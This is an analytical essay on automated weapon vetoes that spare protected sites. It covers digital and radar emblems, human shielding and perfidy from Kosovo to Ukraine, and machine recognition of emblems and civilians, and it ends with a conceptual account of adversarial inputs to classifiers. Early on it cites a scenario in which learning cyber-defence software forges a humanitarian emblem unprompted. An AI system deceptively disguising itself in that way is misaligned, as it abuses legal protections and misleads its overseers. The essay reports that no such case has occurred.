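Because the statement names particular addresses, copying it to another server achieves nothing. This safeguard is hard to reproduce for an ambulance, which has no fixed address and whose number plate anyone can copy. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the requirements for an internet standard, limits the emblems of the law of war to digital services for now but leaves room for later standards to mark physical things. The ICRC's project is therefore more a model for a weapon's veto than a ready-made part of one.

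There may soon be more fakes to guard against, including some that software creates without being told to. Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, describe this risk in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). Software that defends a military network and learns by trial and error might discover that attackers tend to avoid the ICRC's systems, and then disguise its own network as one of them. Kwik and Wiese report no case of this, and they think such software is extremely unlikely to forge an emblem that relies on certificates.

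The project is still in testing. In October 2024, an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations encouraged the ICRC to continue. According to Ermert's *DIEM*, standards work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical rules, started late because participants disagreed about how many kinds of organisation should benefit. A working group began in July 2025. The timetable in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* called for a last round of comments on the requirements by that November, but the requirements were still a draft in July 2026. The UN's telecommunications agency began work on two technical reports on digital emblems in December 2025, according to ITU-T's *Reply to LS on initiation of two new work items*.

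*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) presents another prototype, with security proofs. Kwik and Wiese mention that an exercise at NATO's cyber defence centre tested ADEM, but give no results. On 9 July 2026, the ICRC launched a phase meant to make the emblem operational. Its director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said at the launch that no recognised digital emblem yet existed, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques* (2026) reports that the coming tests will cover deployment, detection and verification in real conditions. In November the ICRC presented the project at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, according to its own *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

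### Who holds the keys

According to SRF's *Digitales Rotes Kreuz*, the test phase also has to settle who will confirm that an organisation is really humanitarian. Fainchtein and colleagues require authorisation from a state, another party to the conflict or some other legally competent body. They rule out any central authority, so no outsider can withhold protection from one side's hospitals. The painted emblem works the same way.

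It also means that the people with the most to gain from cheating can authorise their own emblems. If an army wants to move shells under a red cross, its own government can endorse the truck with a valid signature. The certificate shows who vouched for the truck, but not what is inside. It is still useful as evidence, because a government can blame a painted cross on a rogue unit but would find it harder to disown its own signature. In the simple model of the opponent's choice, that raises c, the cost of faking, for governments that care about their reputation.

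Stolen keys are a more ordinary problem. A thief could sign new emblems until the endorsement expired or the authority revoked it, so Fainchtein and colleagues require some safeguard, such as revocation or short-lived credentials. But a weapon that last downloaded the list of revoked keys a week ago may accept an emblem signed with a key stolen six days ago. Short-lived credentials limit the damage without a list, but a besieged hospital with no internet connection could not renew them.

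Revocation can also punish a whole side. Hinck and colleagues point out that an authority could cancel every emblem an offending faction uses. The threat might deter cheating, but carrying it out would strip protection from real patients because of what their commanders did. Defenders of the veto reject similar reasoning about human shields.

### An emblem that radar can read

Hinck and colleagues, who work at German armed forces institutions, focus on weapons rather than networks. Only a sensor that detects visible light at sufficient resolution can pick up a painted cross, but many missiles and shells rely on radar or infrared. Their "cross-frequency" emblem would add signals that radar and infrared sensors can detect.

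A hospital would broadcast a radar signal containing its position and a secure code. An approaching weapon would find its own position by GPS and check a database to see whether a protected site stood at that location and whether the code was authentic. It would then send a short-range radio query to a tag at the hospital. If the tag replied, the weapon would have to abandon the attack and leave the area. If a step failed, for instance because the database was unreachable, a person could decide.

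To control misuse, the hospital's code would come with a certificate like those that websites use. These certificates take up one or two kilobytes, and a passive radio tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate. Hinck and colleagues consider schemes without a central authority, such as a blockchain, but find them complex and prone to error. They would make the ICRC the central authority. D'Cunha and Vignati insist on decentralised control, which suggests that the ICRC may not want that role.

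| | ICRC digital emblem | Cross-frequency emblem |
|---|---|---|
| What it marks | Servers and network services | Hospitals, vehicles and people |
| Who authorises it | States, other parties to the conflict or other competent bodies | A central authority, preferably the ICRC |
| How an attacker checks it | A query the target should not notice | Radar code, database query and an exchange with the site |
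| How protection ends | Expiry, revocation or removal by the issuer | Revocation |
| Stage | Prototype in testing | Proposal |

The two designs differ most sharply on whether the target may notice the check. Hinck and colleagues see a benefit in alerting the target, because contact could come up to 30 seconds before a missile arrives and people might have time to leave the building. Fainchtein and colleagues want checks to be undetectable, since otherwise anyone could display an emblem and use it as an alarm. Armies are more likely to adopt a check that does not give away their attacks, but an undetectable check leaves weaker evidence afterwards. Investigators could show that an emblem was there to be read, but they could not show that the attacker had read it without the attacker's cooperation.

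Broadcasting also reveals the medics' location to everyone. This matters little for a large hospital, since its location is rarely a secret. But an ambulance travelling with troops could reveal the whole unit's position, and some forces attack medics deliberately. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that an emblem can make an attack more likely, so they want issuers to be able to remove one without leaving a trace. Hinck and colleagues would keep long-range transmitters off mobile units and use short-range tags or visual emblems instead. However, a missile flying at 250 metres per second that detects a tag from 500 metres away has two seconds to respond.

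For people on foot, Hinck and colleagues raise the possibility of putting a radio tag on every weapon in the world and treating anyone without a tag as protected. They say this would need the agreement of all nations. It would also make the veto very easy to trigger falsely, because a fighter would only have to remove the tag.

Whatever the technology, designers have to decide what happens when a vehicle has a painted red cross but no valid credential. If the paint alone still stops the attack, cheats will go on using paint, and the new system changes little. If the weapon ignores the paint, an ambulance can be destroyed because its signal was jammed, its battery died or its village was too poor to have the equipment. The law does not permit ignoring the paint, because the digital emblem leaves existing protections unchanged, as ICTjournal and D'Cunha and Vignati both stress. Designers can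 defensibly treat a missing credential only as one reason among several to look more closely.

### More sensors, more time and less force

One way to examine a target more closely is to add sensors. Hinck and colleagues describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that checks a target's shape, material and temperature and attacks only if at least two of the three match. It holds fire when the sensor readings conflict too much. But if a veto needed matching readings to block an attack, conflicting readings would let the attack go ahead.

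Suppose each of three independent sensors recognises a real ambulance 90% of the time and is fooled by a fake 30% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show the trade-off:

| Sensors that must report protection | Real ambulances spared | Fakes spared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| At least two | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| All three | 72.9% | 2.7% |

Requiring two reports looks attractive here, but it still exposes almost 3% of ambulances. The benefit also shrinks if the sensors share a weakness. A captured ambulance carrying shells would fool all three, because it really is an ambulance.

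Time can help in a similar way. Unlike an artillery shell, a drone that can stay in the air for hours can circle and see who gets out of a vehicle. But Hinck and colleagues warn that even a pause for human review gives the other side time to defend itself and perhaps destroy the waiting weapon. If a rocket launcher needs five minutes to drive away, a six-minute check protects it as well as a permanent veto would.

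Mistakes do less harm when the attacker uses less force. The attacker could follow a suspicious ambulance, or send troops to stop and search it, instead of bombing it. This is easier for an army that controls the roads than for one firing from 300 kilometres away. Stopping an ambulance can still do harm, because a patient can die at a checkpoint, and D'Cunha and Vignati note that the duty to respect medical services includes not interfering with their work. Galliott and Scholz go further and would have MinAI take no action at all, lethal or non-lethal, against protected people or sites.

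### Secret and varied thresholds

Designers might also keep the limit on expected civilian deaths secret or vary it. This could make human shielding worse than a fixed, known limit does. With the earlier limit of 10, an opponent puts 11 people on the roof, and nobody dies. If the software instead picks a limit at random from 5 to 15 for each planned attack, the strike on those 11 people goes ahead in 5 cases out of 11. If each strike kills everyone on the roof, an average of 5 people die per planned attack. An opponent who wants to be certain of preventing the strike needs 16 people. Varying the limit therefore leads to either deaths or more hostages, unless the uncertainty persuades the opponent to stop using shields.

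Honoring emblems at random would be even harder to defend, because some real ambulances would lose their protection. Designers could instead have forces check a random share of marked vehicles more closely. This could deter some fakers, as occasional ticket inspections deter some fare dodgers, and would at most delay honest drivers. But if faking an emblem costs no more than the coat of paint in the earlier example, occasional checks would fall far short of the 99% detection rate needed in that case. They would then be a weak deterrent unless those caught faced a severe penalty.

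Galliott and Scholz call for worldwide open access to MinAI's code and training data, so that researchers keep finding weaknesses, poorer countries can afford the technology, and companies that leave it out face moral pressure. They also want countries to share technical data through the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Openness suits emblem recognition, since everyone already knows what a red cross looks like. It is much less suitable for patrol schedules and the choice of vehicles to inspect, which a military could keep secret from the enemy while showing them to its lawyers.

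### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Most of these measures produce suspicion rather than proof, so someone has to decide whether to abort. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could step in when the signals are unclear, or could be required to take part in every decision to abort. The second arrangement is dangerous if the attack continues until that person answers, because a hospital would lose its protection if the radio link broke. If the weapon holds fire while it waits, the attacker loses the target instead. An opponent could jam the link to stop an attack this way, which is a serious problem when the target is about to kill people but tolerable when it is a parked truck.

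A reviewer who sees only the weapon's camera picture may be no harder to fool than the software. In the Lieber Institute's scenario of the false medical convoy, the transponder codes and registry entries would have looked just as convincing to a person. Human review helps when the reviewer has other information, such as a record of where the vehicle came from or a way to contact the other side's medical service. But review also takes time. If each case took ten minutes, the fourteen flagged vehicles in the surveillance example would occupy one reviewer for more than two hours, and an opponent could lengthen the queue by painting more vehicles.

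### Why a real trigger remains

Extra sensors, a longer look or a human reviewer would not help against human shields, because they would only confirm that the shields are there. Better perception can at most give a more accurate count and reveal any dummies. It cannot settle whether the shields' expected deaths would be excessive.

Authentication doesn't help when fighters set up mortars in a hospital courtyard, because the hospital's certificate is still valid. A more dependable emblem might even give fighters more reason to use the courtyard.

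Detecting more fakes could also push opponents towards using human shields. With the simple model's earlier figures, human shields yield a net gain of 8 against a veto that never fails, and a painted emblem yields 9.9 if the attacker never detects the deception. Once the attacker detects more than 19% of fakes, the opponent does better with human shields. Real opponents may lose more by using human shields than the model assumes, or have no civilians within reach. But a designer who makes the veto harder to trigger falsely, while leaving the incentive to use real civilians unchanged, should expect some opponents to switch.

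## How often protection is exploited, and whether restraint causes it

Opponents certainly exploit civilian protection in some wars, but nobody can say how often they do so overall. It is much less certain that they do it because attackers hold back, since researchers have barely tested that idea. The case for loosening a veto depends on both assumptions, that exploitation is common and that restraint causes it.

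Vestner (2019) and Douillard (2021), in *Human shields in contemporary conflicts*, both write that fighters were increasingly using human shields. Neither gives counts, and there appears to be no dataset that records the practice across wars. Douillard adds that very few studies look beyond the law. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2021), a Canadian think tank, lists users of human shields from Yemen to the Philippines, including Myanmar's armed forces, but says only that they used them "at one time or another". The growth may be real, since more fighting now takes place in cities. It may also reflect the habit Gordon and Perugini found in newspapers of calling anyone near the fighting a shield.

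The known cases are a skewed sample too. If a soldier in civilian clothes gets past a drone, its operator never learns of the disguise, so the disguises that are discovered are mostly the ones that failed. Human shields who prevent an attack attract less attention than those who die in one. Every army also has reason to publicise the enemy's violations and keep quiet about its own.

The firmest evidence comes from courts and confessions, though most allegations never reach a court. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled on human shielding in the case of two Bosnian Croat commanders, Mladen Naletilić and Vinko Martinović, and sentenced them to 20 and 18 years for their crimes as a whole. In the crisis before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein openly said he was willing to use citizens of "aggressive nations" as shields. In 2000, the European Court of Human Rights found insufficient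 evidence for a Turkish widow's claim that security forces had used her husband as a shield.

### Human shields from Kosovo to Ukraine

The most serious allegation from Kosovo concerns the military camp at Korisa, which NATO bombed in May 1999. A survivor told German radio that Serbian police had held refugees there as shields. Yugoslav officials accused NATO of bombing refugees, and NATO replied that the camp was a legitimate target. If the police meant to deter an attack, NATO had to know the civilians were there, and it is unclear whether it did. Nobody disputes that other civilians volunteered. In Belgrade, crowds wearing paper targets gathered on the bridges in front of television cameras. NATO left those bridges standing, but France's president, Jacques Chirac, later attributed this to French objections.

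Douillard writes that in Iraq in 2003 the Fedayeen Saddam, a paramilitary force loyal to the regime, deliberately mixed with civilians and fought from behind women and children. Vestner adds that Iraqi forces placed air-defence missiles in and around civilian areas. The missiles are weaker evidence of shielding, because a launcher that defends a city has to be in or near it. Fighters also veered towards civilian vehicles whenever American helicopters appeared, which is harder to explain as anything other than shielding. The Iraqi government fell within weeks, and no court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

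The evidence is much better for the Islamic State in Mosul. Douillard reports that its fighters kept 100,000 civilians in their homes by welding doors shut and setting explosive traps around the houses, and mentions no denial by the group. In March 2017 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, condemned the group for using "children, men and women to shield themselves from attack". Welding doors shut is a deliberate act, so intent is easier to establish here than in most cases.

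The figure of 100,000 is less reliable because it seems to count everyone trapped in the area, not just people at particular targets. The ICRC (2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary city under attack, where the estimated number of shields rises within days from tens of thousands to 100,000 and includes people who merely live near the fighters.

Both sides in Gaza have been accused of using human shields. Israeli leaders say the destruction there is unavoidable because Hamas uses human shields and operates from hospitals and schools (Elgindy and Lurie-Pardes 2024). Hamas denies using human shields. There is good evidence that Palestinian armed groups have put weapons in civilian places. In July 2014, for example, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees found about 20 rockets in one of its schools.

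But that school was empty, so the rockets were protected by the building's status as a school, not by the presence of pupils. Gaza is also so crowded that fighters would be near civilians almost wherever they went, which makes it hard to prove that they intended to use civilians as shields. Law for Palestine's *Caught in Cross fire* (2022), an article from an advocacy group, examines what the International Criminal Court would have to establish against Palestinian factions.

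The main accusation against Israeli forces is that soldiers have made Palestinians go ahead of them into danger. Critics earlier made the same accusation about the warning procedure that Israel's Supreme Court banned in 2005. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that seven Palestinians said soldiers had used them as shields in Gaza or the West Bank, and that two Israeli soldiers said they had taken part. The army said that it prohibits the practice and was investigating several cases.

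These accounts are better evidence of intent than the presence of rockets in a school, because some come from the people accused. But nine accounts cannot show how common the practice was. When the International Criminal Court's prosecutor sought warrants against Hamas and Israeli leaders in May 2024, neither set of charges included the use of human shields.

The best-known case in Ukraine is Yahidne, a village north-east of Kyiv. The UN human rights office reported that Russian soldiers held more than 300 residents in a school basement for most of March 2022 and used the building above as a base. Russia denies committing war crimes in Ukraine. *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), an article by the journalist David Kirichenko in AI Frontiers, states that Russian troops have used dozens of civilians as shields, but most of his sources are Ukrainian soldiers.

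In August 2022 Amnesty International said that Ukrainian forces had endangered civilians by setting up bases in residential areas, including in schools and hospitals, but it did not accuse them of using human shields. President Volodymyr Zelensky rejected the report. The evidence of shielding is much stronger at Yahidne, where Russian soldiers kept the residents in the building.

### Civilian clothes under drones

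Kirichenko reports that Russian troops have operated in civilian clothes and civilian vehicles to avoid drones, which caused roughly 70–80% of battlefield casualties in Ukraine by May 2025. In 2023 a Ukrainian drone pilot had predicted to him that Russians would start using civilian vehicles. Kirichenko quotes Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, who wrote in April 2025 that the Russians often used scouts in civilian clothes in urban areas, some of them unarmed.

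Later reports describe the same tactic on several parts of the front. According to Militarnyi's *Russian Troops Use “Goat” Tactic*, Ukraine's 7th Airborne Forces Corps said that Russian soldiers near Pokrovsk increasingly disguised themselves to avoid drones and artillery. The corps also said that women soldiers were posing as local residents while carrying ammunition. Julian Röpcke, a reporter for the German newspaper Bild, published a video from the area showing groups of men in black sportswear and trainers, whom he identified as Russian soldiers.

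Ukrainian border guards on the Huliaipole front reported that men in civilian clothes watched their positions for some time before trying to slip past, and that two of the men died (Balachuk, 2025, *Russian soldiers disguised as civilians attempt to infiltrate Ukrainian rear positions*). In April 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence published an intercepted conversation as evidence that Russian soldiers near Orikhiv were dressing as civilians to avoid aerial surveillance, according to UNITED24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian government outlet.

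Nearly all of this evidence comes from one side of the war. Röpcke's video is more independent, though sportswear alone does not prove that its wearer is a soldier. Still, different units in different places reported much the same conduct over about a year, so the tactic is probably real. The reports do not show what share of Russian infiltrators use it.

Civilian disguise works in Pokrovsk because Ukrainian soldiers hold their fire. Forces News' *Perfidy in Pokrovsk* quotes a Ukrainian officer on the situation in the city: "We cannot fire on civilians." The officer added that people in civilian clothes sometimes join gunfights and damage Ukrainian positions.

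Ukrainian restraint makes it safer for Russian soldiers to pose as civilians, but it doesn't explain why the tactic has spread now. Surveillance drones have made it more dangerous to look like a soldier. A commander in Ukraine's 68th Brigade told The Independent that the Russians had long since stopped attacking with 16 to 20 vehicles at a time, because the Ukrainians find the vehicles and burn them. Soldiers who have to cross the same ground on foot use anything that might hide them. Forces News reports that they also wait for fog, darkness and bad weather, which help hide them regardless of Ukrainian restraint.

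Civilian vehicles are more ambiguous than civilian clothes. Kirichenko's article includes pictures of Russians attacking in civilian vehicles fitted with anti-drone defences. Soldiers in a car covered in military equipment are hardly pretending to be civilians, and an army that is losing armoured vehicles may be using civilian ones as replacements.

Another practice he describes works only if the Ukrainians shoot. Drone footage confirms that Russia has sent wounded soldiers back into combat, some on crutches, and some have reportedly served as "meat probes", sent to draw fire and so reveal Ukrainian positions.

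The Russian and Ukrainian armies make a useful comparison because they have similar drones but appear to treat civilians very differently. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian drone strikes on civilians near the front as pervasive. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documents such attacks in Kherson, including one on a 23-year-old woman whom a drone followed for almost 300 metres as she cycled to an appointment. A Ukrainian soldier there would gain little from wearing civilian clothes. If restraint causes soldiers to disguise themselves as civilians, Ukrainians should do it less than Russians. The available reports fit that prediction, but most come from Ukrainian sources, so they would probably look the same if both armies did it.

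### Hospitals, emblems and an unmarked plane

Attackers can also disguise themselves as protected people to get close to a target. On 30 January 2024, about a dozen Israeli forces members, some dressed as women and others as medical staff, entered the Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the West Bank, and killed three Palestinian men. Security cameras filmed the raid, and Israel confirmed it, saying that the men were militants and that one was planning an attack. The legality of the disguises and the killings is disputed.

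Colombia made a rare admission of misusing the red cross itself. In July 2008 Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers freed 15 hostages from the FARC, a rebel army. Two weeks later President Álvaro Uribe admitted that one soldier had worn the Red Cross emblem, and apologised. The rescuers fired no shots, but they captured two of the guards.

In the most recent prominent case, on 2 September 2025, American forces killed 11 people on a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, January 2026) reported that the aircraft had civilian-looking paint and carried its munitions inside the fuselage. Officials who had seen or heard about the surveillance video said the plane flew low enough for the people aboard the boat to see it. The boat turned back towards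 Venezuela before the first strike.

Several officials confirmed the paintwork to the Washington Post, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. plane used in boat strike* (2026). In ABC News' *Painted plane used in 1st military strike in Caribbean* (2026), two people said the plane belonged to a disguised fleet normally reserved for surveillance. The Pentagon did not deny the reports. Its press secretary said the military uses both standard and nonstandard aircraft and that each type goes through a process to ensure it complies with the law. The plane's transponder broadcast a military tail number, but the people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive it.

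Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) links the reports to the erosion of safeguards inside the US military. Just Security argues that the strike was unlawful but that the aircraft's disguise would not have amounted to perfidy even in a real armed conflict, partly because American forces did not need it. They could hit such boats easily and with almost no risk to themselves, and they used recognisable military aircraft in later strikes.

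Whatever the right legal label, these operations differ from a fighter's attempt to hide from a drone. The disguises exploited, or could have exploited, the trust of the nurses in Jenin, the guards in Colombia and the people on the boat, none of whom were holding back an attack out of respect for protected status. A protective veto on a weapon would therefore be irrelevant to these operations unless the weapon was guarding the place the disguised soldiers wanted to enter.

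None of the cases in this section involves an automated veto. Each tactic relied on people's restraint, on their trust, or on neither. The software Kirichenko describes in Ukraine seems to have no veto to exploit. A Ukrainian guardsman told him that AI guidance sometimes locks onto a vehicle whether or not it is civilian.

There is evidence that soldiers adapt to targeting software, though. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, June 2026) describes Russian military vehicles painted with vivid stripes to confuse the computer vision on Ukrainian drones. The stripes make a truck look unlike anything in the classifier's training images. This is ordinary camouflage, and the laboratory expects any one pattern to work only until engineers retrain the classifier. An army that repaints its trucks to defeat a classifier would presumably also look for ways to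 trigger a veto.

### Other reasons to be near civilians

Human shields can deter an attack only if the attacker cares about them, but that doesn't mean more careful attackers cause more shielding. Douillard traces the practice back to the seventh century, long before modern rules protecting civilians. During the American Civil War, the Union army put clergymen on trains to stop Confederate irregulars from attacking them. This could work if the irregulars were reluctant to kill clergymen, even if they had no general commitment to sparing civilians.

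Some of what counts as human shielding doesn't exploit restraint. In October 2020, Myanmar's army allegedly forced farmers, including children, to walk in front of its troops along a mined path, where a mine would explode no matter who stepped on it. The same applies when soldiers send a detainee into a house that may contain a booby trap. In the case against Martinović, prisoners had to wear camouflage uniforms and carry wooden rifles towards enemy lines, which made them look like soldiers to the enemy. Such victims face danger in soldiers' place, and neither a looser nor a stricter veto on the enemy's drones would help them.

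Fighters also live among civilians for reasons unrelated to deterrence. They need food, shelter and recruits, and a movement that wants to govern people has to live among them. The Islamic State, for example, had ruled Mosul for more than two years before the battle to retake it began. Cities also offer walls, cellars and short lines of sight to a force that would be destroyed in open country.

Concealment is a separate benefit, which the word "shield" tends to obscure. A guerrilla who looks like everyone else in a market is hard to find, even for an enemy willing to kill civilians. Shields have to be visible, because they work by making the attacker think about their deaths. Hostages tied to a tank and crowds on a bridge are meant to be seen, while a rocket in a cupboard is meant to stay hidden. Evidence of whether a commander displayed civilians or hid among them would therefore help to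 separate the two motives, although a commander can have both.

These other motives make simple comparisons between wars misleading. Suppose that researchers studied 40 battles and that restraint had no effect on shielding, which was just more common in cities. Suppose also that armies were more restrained in cities because more civilians were watching and at risk. The invented figures below show the number of battles with shielding:

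| | Restrained attacker | Unrestrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| City | 9 of 15 | 3 of 5 |
| Open country | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| All battles | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Restrained and unrestrained attackers both meet shielding in 60% of battles in cities and 20% in open country. The overall rate is higher for restrained attackers, at 50% against 30%, because a larger share of their battles are in cities, so the difference doesn't support loosening the rules.

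Causation could also run the other way, with armies adopting stricter rules because the enemy has moved in among civilians. Humphreys notes that fighters' mingling with civilians and the state's violence are joint outcomes, since each side takes the other into account, so a correlation between them would need careful interpretation. In his slides on human shields, he leaves open whether the project should have an empirical part.

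### What happened in Pakistan

The American drone campaign in Pakistan comes closest to a test, because researchers have studied both the strikes and what militants did next. *The drawbacks of drones* (Gartzke and Walsh, 2022) found that strikes encouraged militants to move their operations into cities, where they faced unfamiliar ground and a stronger government and turned more to terrorist attacks on civilians. Strikes that killed militants increased these attacks in cities, but civilian deaths from strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism.

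This shows that fighters relocate in response to drones, but it is less clear that they moved to use civilians as shields. ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, reports that only 4 of some 370 strikes hit targets outside the tribal areas along the Afghan border, so militants who left for Karachi or Lahore were moving to places where drones almost never struck. Others moved to parts of the tribal areas that had seen fewer strikes, which suggests that safety mattered more to them than having civilians nearby. The United States also had diplomatic reasons not to bomb Pakistan's largest cities, apart from the deaths it would have caused.

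In Humphreys's model, fighters consider how dangerous it is to stay away from civilians. If the attacker's drones make the countryside deadlier, more fighters will move into towns even though the attacker is no more careful than before. The attacker might then wrongly conclude that its restraint attracted them.

A better test would compare what militants did before and after a change in the rules, while the drones stayed the same. The Obama administration's near-certainty standard, which Dunlap blamed for much of the recent success of shielding, was such a change. In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of strikes in Pakistan. They interviewed officials to find out when the standard took effect, which was 18 to 30 months before President Obama announced it in May 2013. They compared civilian deaths before and after that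 date and estimated that the policy prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or 2 per strike.

These numbers are death counts, which extra shielding might not have changed. Under a near-certainty rule, a commander who saw children beside a militant would be expected to call off the strike, so successful shielding would add no deaths. To test Dunlap's claim, researchers would need to count cancelled strikes or find out how often militants travelled with families before and after the change.

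The delay between the change in practice and its announcement could help show whether opponents respond to published rules. Until the speech in May 2013, militants could learn about the new standard only by noticing that the drones fired less readily. Afterwards they could read about it. A rise in shielding after the speech, but not after the earlier change in practice, would suggest that they responded to the published rule. This matters for a coded veto because its designers might keep the threshold secret.

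The battle of Mosul is weak evidence against a simple link between restraint and the use of human shields. From late 2016, the coalition made it easier for lower-ranking commanders to call in air strikes, yet the Islamic State kept using residents as shields until the last weeks of the battle in 2017. By then its fighters were surrounded and may have had no better option.

### Who gets the blame

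An opponent's gain from each civilian killed (b in the earlier model) depends partly on whom people blame for the death. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Shapiro, 2014) summarises a study of the war in Iraq, which found that insurgent attacks tended to increase after coalition forces killed civilians and to fall after insurgents did. The likely reason is that angry civilians give less information to the side that harmed them. The backlash against insurgents did not appear in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular.

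*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Imai and Blair, 2011) found a similar imbalance in Afghanistan. The survey covered 204 villages in mainly Pashtun provinces, where the Taliban was strong. Because respondents might be afraid to say whom they supported, it asked about policies and varied which side endorsed each one. People who had suffered harm from the NATO-led force supported it less and the Taliban more, but harm from the Taliban did not increase support for the NATO-led force.

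Together these results suggest that b can be well above zero where an armed group is already popular, and lower or even negative where it is not. That fits Humphreys's finding that rebels gain from drawing fire only if they start out fairly popular. But neither study isolates the deaths of human shields, where one side moves civilians into danger and the other fires. Afghan villagers who blamed NATO for an ordinary air strike might have divided the blame differently if they had seen the Taliban force people onto the roof.

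The reaction of the attacker's own public also helps determine whether leaders will authorise a strike. *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, by Johns and Davies, reports four survey experiments that used representative samples in the United States and Britain and invented news about Western military action. The number of civilian deaths affected support much more than who the victims were or how the story described them. This suggests that a human shield's death would affect support about as much as any other civilian death.

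In American experiments described by OpenGlobalRights, by contrast, participants choosing how to attack a Taliban target were significantly more likely to prefer the deadlier strike if the victims were political supporters of the Taliban rather than opponents. Nearly two-thirds preferred the deadlier strike even when the civilian deaths were intentional. If the same attitude applied to human shields, an attacker could gain support by persuading its public that the shields had volunteered.

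Roblin's dissertation, as summarised by Inkstick, varied the attacker's state of mind in six survey experiments, two of them with nationally representative samples. Support for using force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. The deaths of people standing in plain view on a target are foreseeable, so this result predicts more opposition to those deaths than to accidental ones. Blaming the enemy for putting the civilians there might reduce that opposition. An experiment to measure this effect would have to keep the number of deaths constant and vary only whether the civilians lived there, volunteered or were forced to stay.

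## Whether machines can tell false protection from real

Reliable detection of fake ambulances would remove much of the pressure to weaken a veto, because attackers could strike the fakes without endangering real ones. How reliable detection is depends on the task. Recognising an emblem means finding a red cross in an image, while recognising a civilian means classifying a person who usually wears no marking. Judging whether either is genuine means working out whether the ambulance carries patients or shells, and whether a man in a tracksuit is a resident or a soldier. Software that is excellent at finding red crosses may still be unable to tell which vehicles are entitled to display them.

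### Tests of emblem and surrender recognition

Emblems should be relatively easy for a machine to recognise. A red cross is a simple shape in a strong colour, and *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points to the systems that already read road signs from moving cars as a model.

It is less clear that armies check whether their software can do this. In April 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reported that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian actors and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. A department directive does require legal reviews of autonomous weapons. But protective emblems appear to be missing from the data used to train military models, or to be treated as background noise, and the article says the department's test procedures therefore do not cover them. This is an outside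 analysis, not an official finding, and a particular programme may well test for emblems without a rule requiring it.

The article proposes pass/fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to certify that a system accounts for local aid organisations. Many of these use their own logos instead of the protective emblems, and their armoured vehicles, guarded compounds and regular contact with armed groups can look military. Such tests would fill a gap, but a system could pass the emblem test by never recommending a strike when it detects a red cross, even a fake one.

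Surrender is harder to recognise because it is an action. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* shows images from Australian trials in which software picked out a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands in the air and a rifle lying apart from them. The images are highly magnified, and a few successes don't establish an error rate. A more promising idea in the same paper is to track whether someone holding a gun drops it and then raises both hands. That sequence would be harder to fake than a pose, although a fighter with a second weapon could still fake it.

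### Recognising civilians

Civilians have no standard appearance because the law defines a civilian, roughly, as anyone who does not belong to an armed force. A camera can only detect clues to that status, such as a uniform, a weapon or a child's height.

Published military tests mostly do not address this problem. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated publicly available models on military footage, but it merged cars and buses with tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class so that it could include models trained on civilian images. A high score would show that a model can find vehicles, but not that it can tell a bus from a tank. *AutoDetect* (2025) separates civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, but its dataset has only 1,456 images, and its creators note that large public military datasets are scarce.

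Accuracy can also vary widely from one video to another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a general-purpose model, with no extra training for the task, on three videos of military vehicles in Ukraine. The model classified 81% correctly in the first video, 88% in the second and 45% in the third. The study aimed to find systematic failures rather than build the best possible classifier, so a specialised system might do better. But an army that tested this model only on the first two videos would expect nearly twice the accuracy it achieved on the third.

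None of these three works measures how well software distinguishes civilians from fighters out of uniform, a distinction a veto would require in a city like Pokrovsk.

The human standard is low, however. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were killed or injured. In the vast majority, people had either missed signs that civilians were present or mistaken civilians for combatants. As a second check on a human decision, even a mediocre detector could save lives by detecting some of the civilians whom people overlook. It will also sometimes call off a lawful strike. The paper predicts that this will rarely happen by accident, but an opponent could cause it on purpose.

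### How an adversarial input works

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. It computes a score for each of its classes and reports the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of internal weights until the right class usually scores highest. The score for "ambulance" therefore depends on whatever combinations of pixels separated ambulances from everything else in the training images. Training does not require these combinations to match the features a person would look for, and many of them mean nothing to people.

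This leaves room for an adversarial input. Suppose a classifier scores "truck" 5 points above "ambulance", and a barely visible change to one pixel can shift the gap by 0.00001 points. A million such changes, all chosen to push toward "ambulance", shift the gap by 10 points, and the classifier reports an ambulance. Small effects do not add up quite so neatly in real networks, but many individually trivial changes can still combine to change how an image is classified.

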